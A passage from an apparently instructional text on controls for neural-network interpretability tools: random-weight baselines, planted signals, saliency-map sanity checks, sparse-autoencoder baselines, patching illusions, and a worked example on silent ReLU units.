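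Running the tool on earlier training checkpoints shows when its output became empty. If the tool gave informative results on an earlier checkpoint, it can work on this architecture, and something in the network has changed since. The network may still contain the information the tool found earlier, though, because a change such as saturation can stop the tool from working.

Random weights remove everything the network has learned but keep its architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies, gives each result a score, and computes

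$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 copies it is about 0.01.

The paper applied the test to linear probes that predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from BERT's activations. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

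The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained layers add, and its result depends on what the researcher randomizes. For a probe that predicts where places are on the globe, the paper kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomized only the later layers. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones.

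### Planting a known signal

For a positive control, the researcher puts a known signal into a network or dataset and checks whether the tool returns it. Hao did this with hand-built LSTMs, for which the correct explanation was known in advance.

A planted signal can also show how weak or rare an effect the tool can detect. In a second version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, some directions appeared in about one input in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. So the lack of an SAE latent for a rare concept is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

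A positive control tests whether a tool can find a signal planted on purpose. A tool that misses an easy planted signal can't be trusted when it returns nothing. Passing the test is less informative, because natural signals may be harder to find than planted ones. TopK had an advantage on artificial data, for example, but Korznikov and colleagues saw no sign of it on a real language model.

### Heatmaps from random networks

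A negative control matters even when a result is empty. If a tool's output doesn't depend on what the network has learned, that output isn't evidence about the learning, whether or not the tool finds something.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this control on heatmap methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 block by block, from output to input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, stayed the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps.

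After several blocks were randomized, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and the sizes of the scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random.

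The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so its heatmap could easily pass for a sensible explanation. An edge detector, which uses no network at all, produced pictures that looked much like some of the heatmaps.

#### Was the test fair?

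Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the correct map may be the same for a trained network and a random one. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks could respond to it, and in that case an accurate method would highlight the digit for both.

They therefore designed tasks where the correct map was known and should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. For the trained network, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso. For a random network, it highlighted both photographs. The method had failed the original test but passed this one, so its maps do depend on the network in at least some tasks.

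Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. One is that pure noise gets an excellent score. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method returns fresh noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. The method appears very sensitive to the weights although it ignores them.

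The other problem is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, and an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit in the first randomized layer receives two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal past a randomized layer that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated.

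When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomization test had given the reverse order. They still accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does, but recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

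*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed its output when the network's weights were randomized, but cautioned that the way the weights are randomized can affect the result.

Given these objections, the test is more useful for casting doubt on a method than for supporting it. If the map stays the same when the correct map should have changed, that is a reason to doubt the method, but a map that changes is only weak evidence for it, because noise would change too.

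### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

SAEs normally return thousands of latents that people can describe in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this depends on the network being trained. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described what activated each latent. To score each description, a language model used it to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent.

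In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A further control scored near chance, so the scoring itself was not meaningless. This control gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which destroyed the link between words and activations. A network with random weights keeps this link, because the same word always enters as the same vector. A latent can therefore respond to a single word and have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing.

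Heap and colleagues did separate the networks with another measurement, how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread increased in later layers, as it should if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. In random models the latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The team claims that high average scores don't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. The problem also doesn't occur in every case. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier studies of one-layer models and of chess found clear differences between trained and random networks.

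Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and put the randomness in the SAE. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or trained the decoder while keeping each direction's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The best of these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The probing test measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as sentiment. The editing test measures whether swapping latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

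No single restricted version achieved all these scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

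Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, though often less than one might expect.

The decoder "kept near random directions" also has more freedom than its name suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.3. Under that limit, the editing score fell slightly to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so the extra freedom doesn't explain most of the result.

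The editing score has its own weakness, which is that a useless SAE can score almost as well as a trained one. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a random decoder had an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5, the level of guessing. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so the metric can't show much about either. The score is the average of how often the chosen fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

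Few latents were dead in any of these SAEs on Gemma: 0.1% in the fully trained version, 0.5% with a fixed decoder and 1% with a fixed encoder. A dictionary can therefore be largely random even when nearly all its latents are active, and a network with many concepts can still produce a dictionary full of dead latents. With more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Researchers tend to check an empty result because it looks like a failure, but a dictionary full of active latents needs the same controls, since its appearance doesn't show whether it came from the network.

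### Forcing a silent unit on

The most direct control is to set a silent unit's activation to a positive value and watch the output. This shows what the unit's outgoing weights would do if it fired, but not that the network ever uses them. If the dead unit in the two-pixel example had an outgoing weight of 5, forcing its activation to 1 would add 5 to the next unit's pre-activation, even though no image could activate the dead unit.

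The same mistake is harder to notice when researchers change a direction in a layer instead of a single unit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 on prompt A and $-1$ on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. The layer's activations are $(1, 0)$ on A and $(-1, 0)$ on B, and the layer has no effect on the difference between the network's outputs on the two prompts.

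Now patch from A into B, but only along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second activation is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes because the patch has switched on a pathway that was inactive on both. The researcher could mistake this change for evidence that the layer carries the difference between A and B. Patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and, correctly, no effect.

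Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a feed-forward layer that contributes very little to completing a sentence with the right name. They consider that the layer might really have two pathways that normally cancel, but think it implausible that so many layers would contain such a pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Patching the whole activation is a useful check under either reading. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a published case in which a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole layer scores exactly 100%.

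To check a silent unit, researchers can look for a real input that turns it on. Forcing the unit on and observing how the network's output changes can guide the search. If chemical names become more likely, for example, chemistry papers are a good place to look.

### A layer with 30% silent units

Suppose a layer has 1,000 ReLU units, and 300 of them never fire on a million tokens of English web text. The numbers in this example are invented.

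The researcher first repeats the test with every token position recorded, because the original software skipped the first token of each document, and adds computer code and text in six other languages. If 120 of the 300 units now fire, their silence was an artifact of the original test. For another 40, an upper bound calculated from the weights is negative, so they are provably dead. The other 140 remain undecided.

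Next she changes the network. If 20 untrained copies of the model have at most three silent units in this layer, against 180 in the trained one, the test described above gives $p = 1/21$, and training is the likely cause. If the copies also had about 180, she would suspect the architecture or the starting weights. She also retrains the model with four other seeds. If each retrained model had between 160 and 200 silent units, that would suggest the training recipe is the cause. Counts near zero would suggest an accident in the original run, such as one oversized update. Copies saved during training could show when the units became silent.

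As a positive control, she takes 50 live units in a copy of the network and lowers their biases until each fires on about one token in 100,000. If the test detects 48 of them, it probably detects most units that fire this often, so most of the 140 either fire less often or are dead. If it detects only 15, she can conclude little from the 140 not firing, and she needs more documents. Even 48 out of 50 is only a rough guide, because a unit with a lowered bias may not fire in the same pattern as a unit that naturally detects rare words.

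The negative control uses another 50 units, which can't fire because their biases are too low. If the software reports any activity for them, it is reading the wrong values. She can also delete the 140 undecided units and run the test text again. If the model's output changes, the recording was wrong.

Finally, she forces each of the 140 units on at a level typical of live units. For comparison, she adds random vectors of the same length as the units' outgoing weight vectors. If a unit has almost no effect, its outgoing weights are probably close to zero, and it would matter little even if it fired. An effect like that of a random vector suggests that the unit never learned a useful output. Suppose six units have a more specific effect and make chemical names more likely. They may be rare detectors, or they may have learned this before they stopped firing. She runs the model on chemistry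 papers, and four of the six units fire.

Of the original 300 units, 124 have now fired on some text, 40 are provably dead, and 136 remain undecided because they might fire on text she hasn't tried. The share of dead units in the layer is therefore between 4% and 17.6%, not 30%.

### A test for each kind of empty output

The same reasoning applies to the other degenerate outputs, but the most useful test differs. In some rows, the likely fact about the network is a property that makes the tool fail, such as redundancy or a large offset in the activations.

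| Degenerate output | Likely artifact | Likely fact about the network | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent unit | The test data lack its trigger, or the threshold is too high | Its weights keep it off | Bound the pre-activation using the weights; if that is inconclusive, test more varied documents |
| Dead latent | The SAE's training settings, or too short a test | The activations have a large offset or vary in few directions | Subtract the mean, retrain the SAE and count again over more data |
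| Saturated activation | Rounding to the limit of the number format | The unit stores information, or training has trapped it | Record it in higher precision, then make a large change to it and measure the output |
| Flat gradient or blank attribution | Rounding, or explaining a probability instead of a logit | The input has no influence, or the function has levelled off | Explain the logit in higher precision, then remove the input |
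| Blank or noisy visualization | The search had no gradient, or no constraint against noise | No input activates the unit | Maximize the pre-activation from several starting images, and check real images too |
| Blank Grad-CAM map | Averaged gradients, clipping or the display scale | The image evidence counts against the class | Print the values before clipping, and multiply each activation by its own gradient |
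| Attention fixed on one token | The map leaves out the value vectors, so the head only looks idle | The head is idle on this text | Measure the length of the head's output, and zero it on several kinds of text |
| No effect from patching or ablation | A poor gradient estimate, an insensitive metric or prompts that are too similar | The component is unused, or others compensate for it | Patch it for real with a second metric, then remove it together with possible backups |
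| Probe at chance | The wrong labels, or a probe that is too simple | The information is absent | Try other labels and a nonlinear probe, with random labels and an untrained network as controls |
| Unrelated words from a lens | The layer uses different directions from the output layer | The model has not computed the answer yet | Train a translator for the layer, and check that erasing what it reads changes the model's output |
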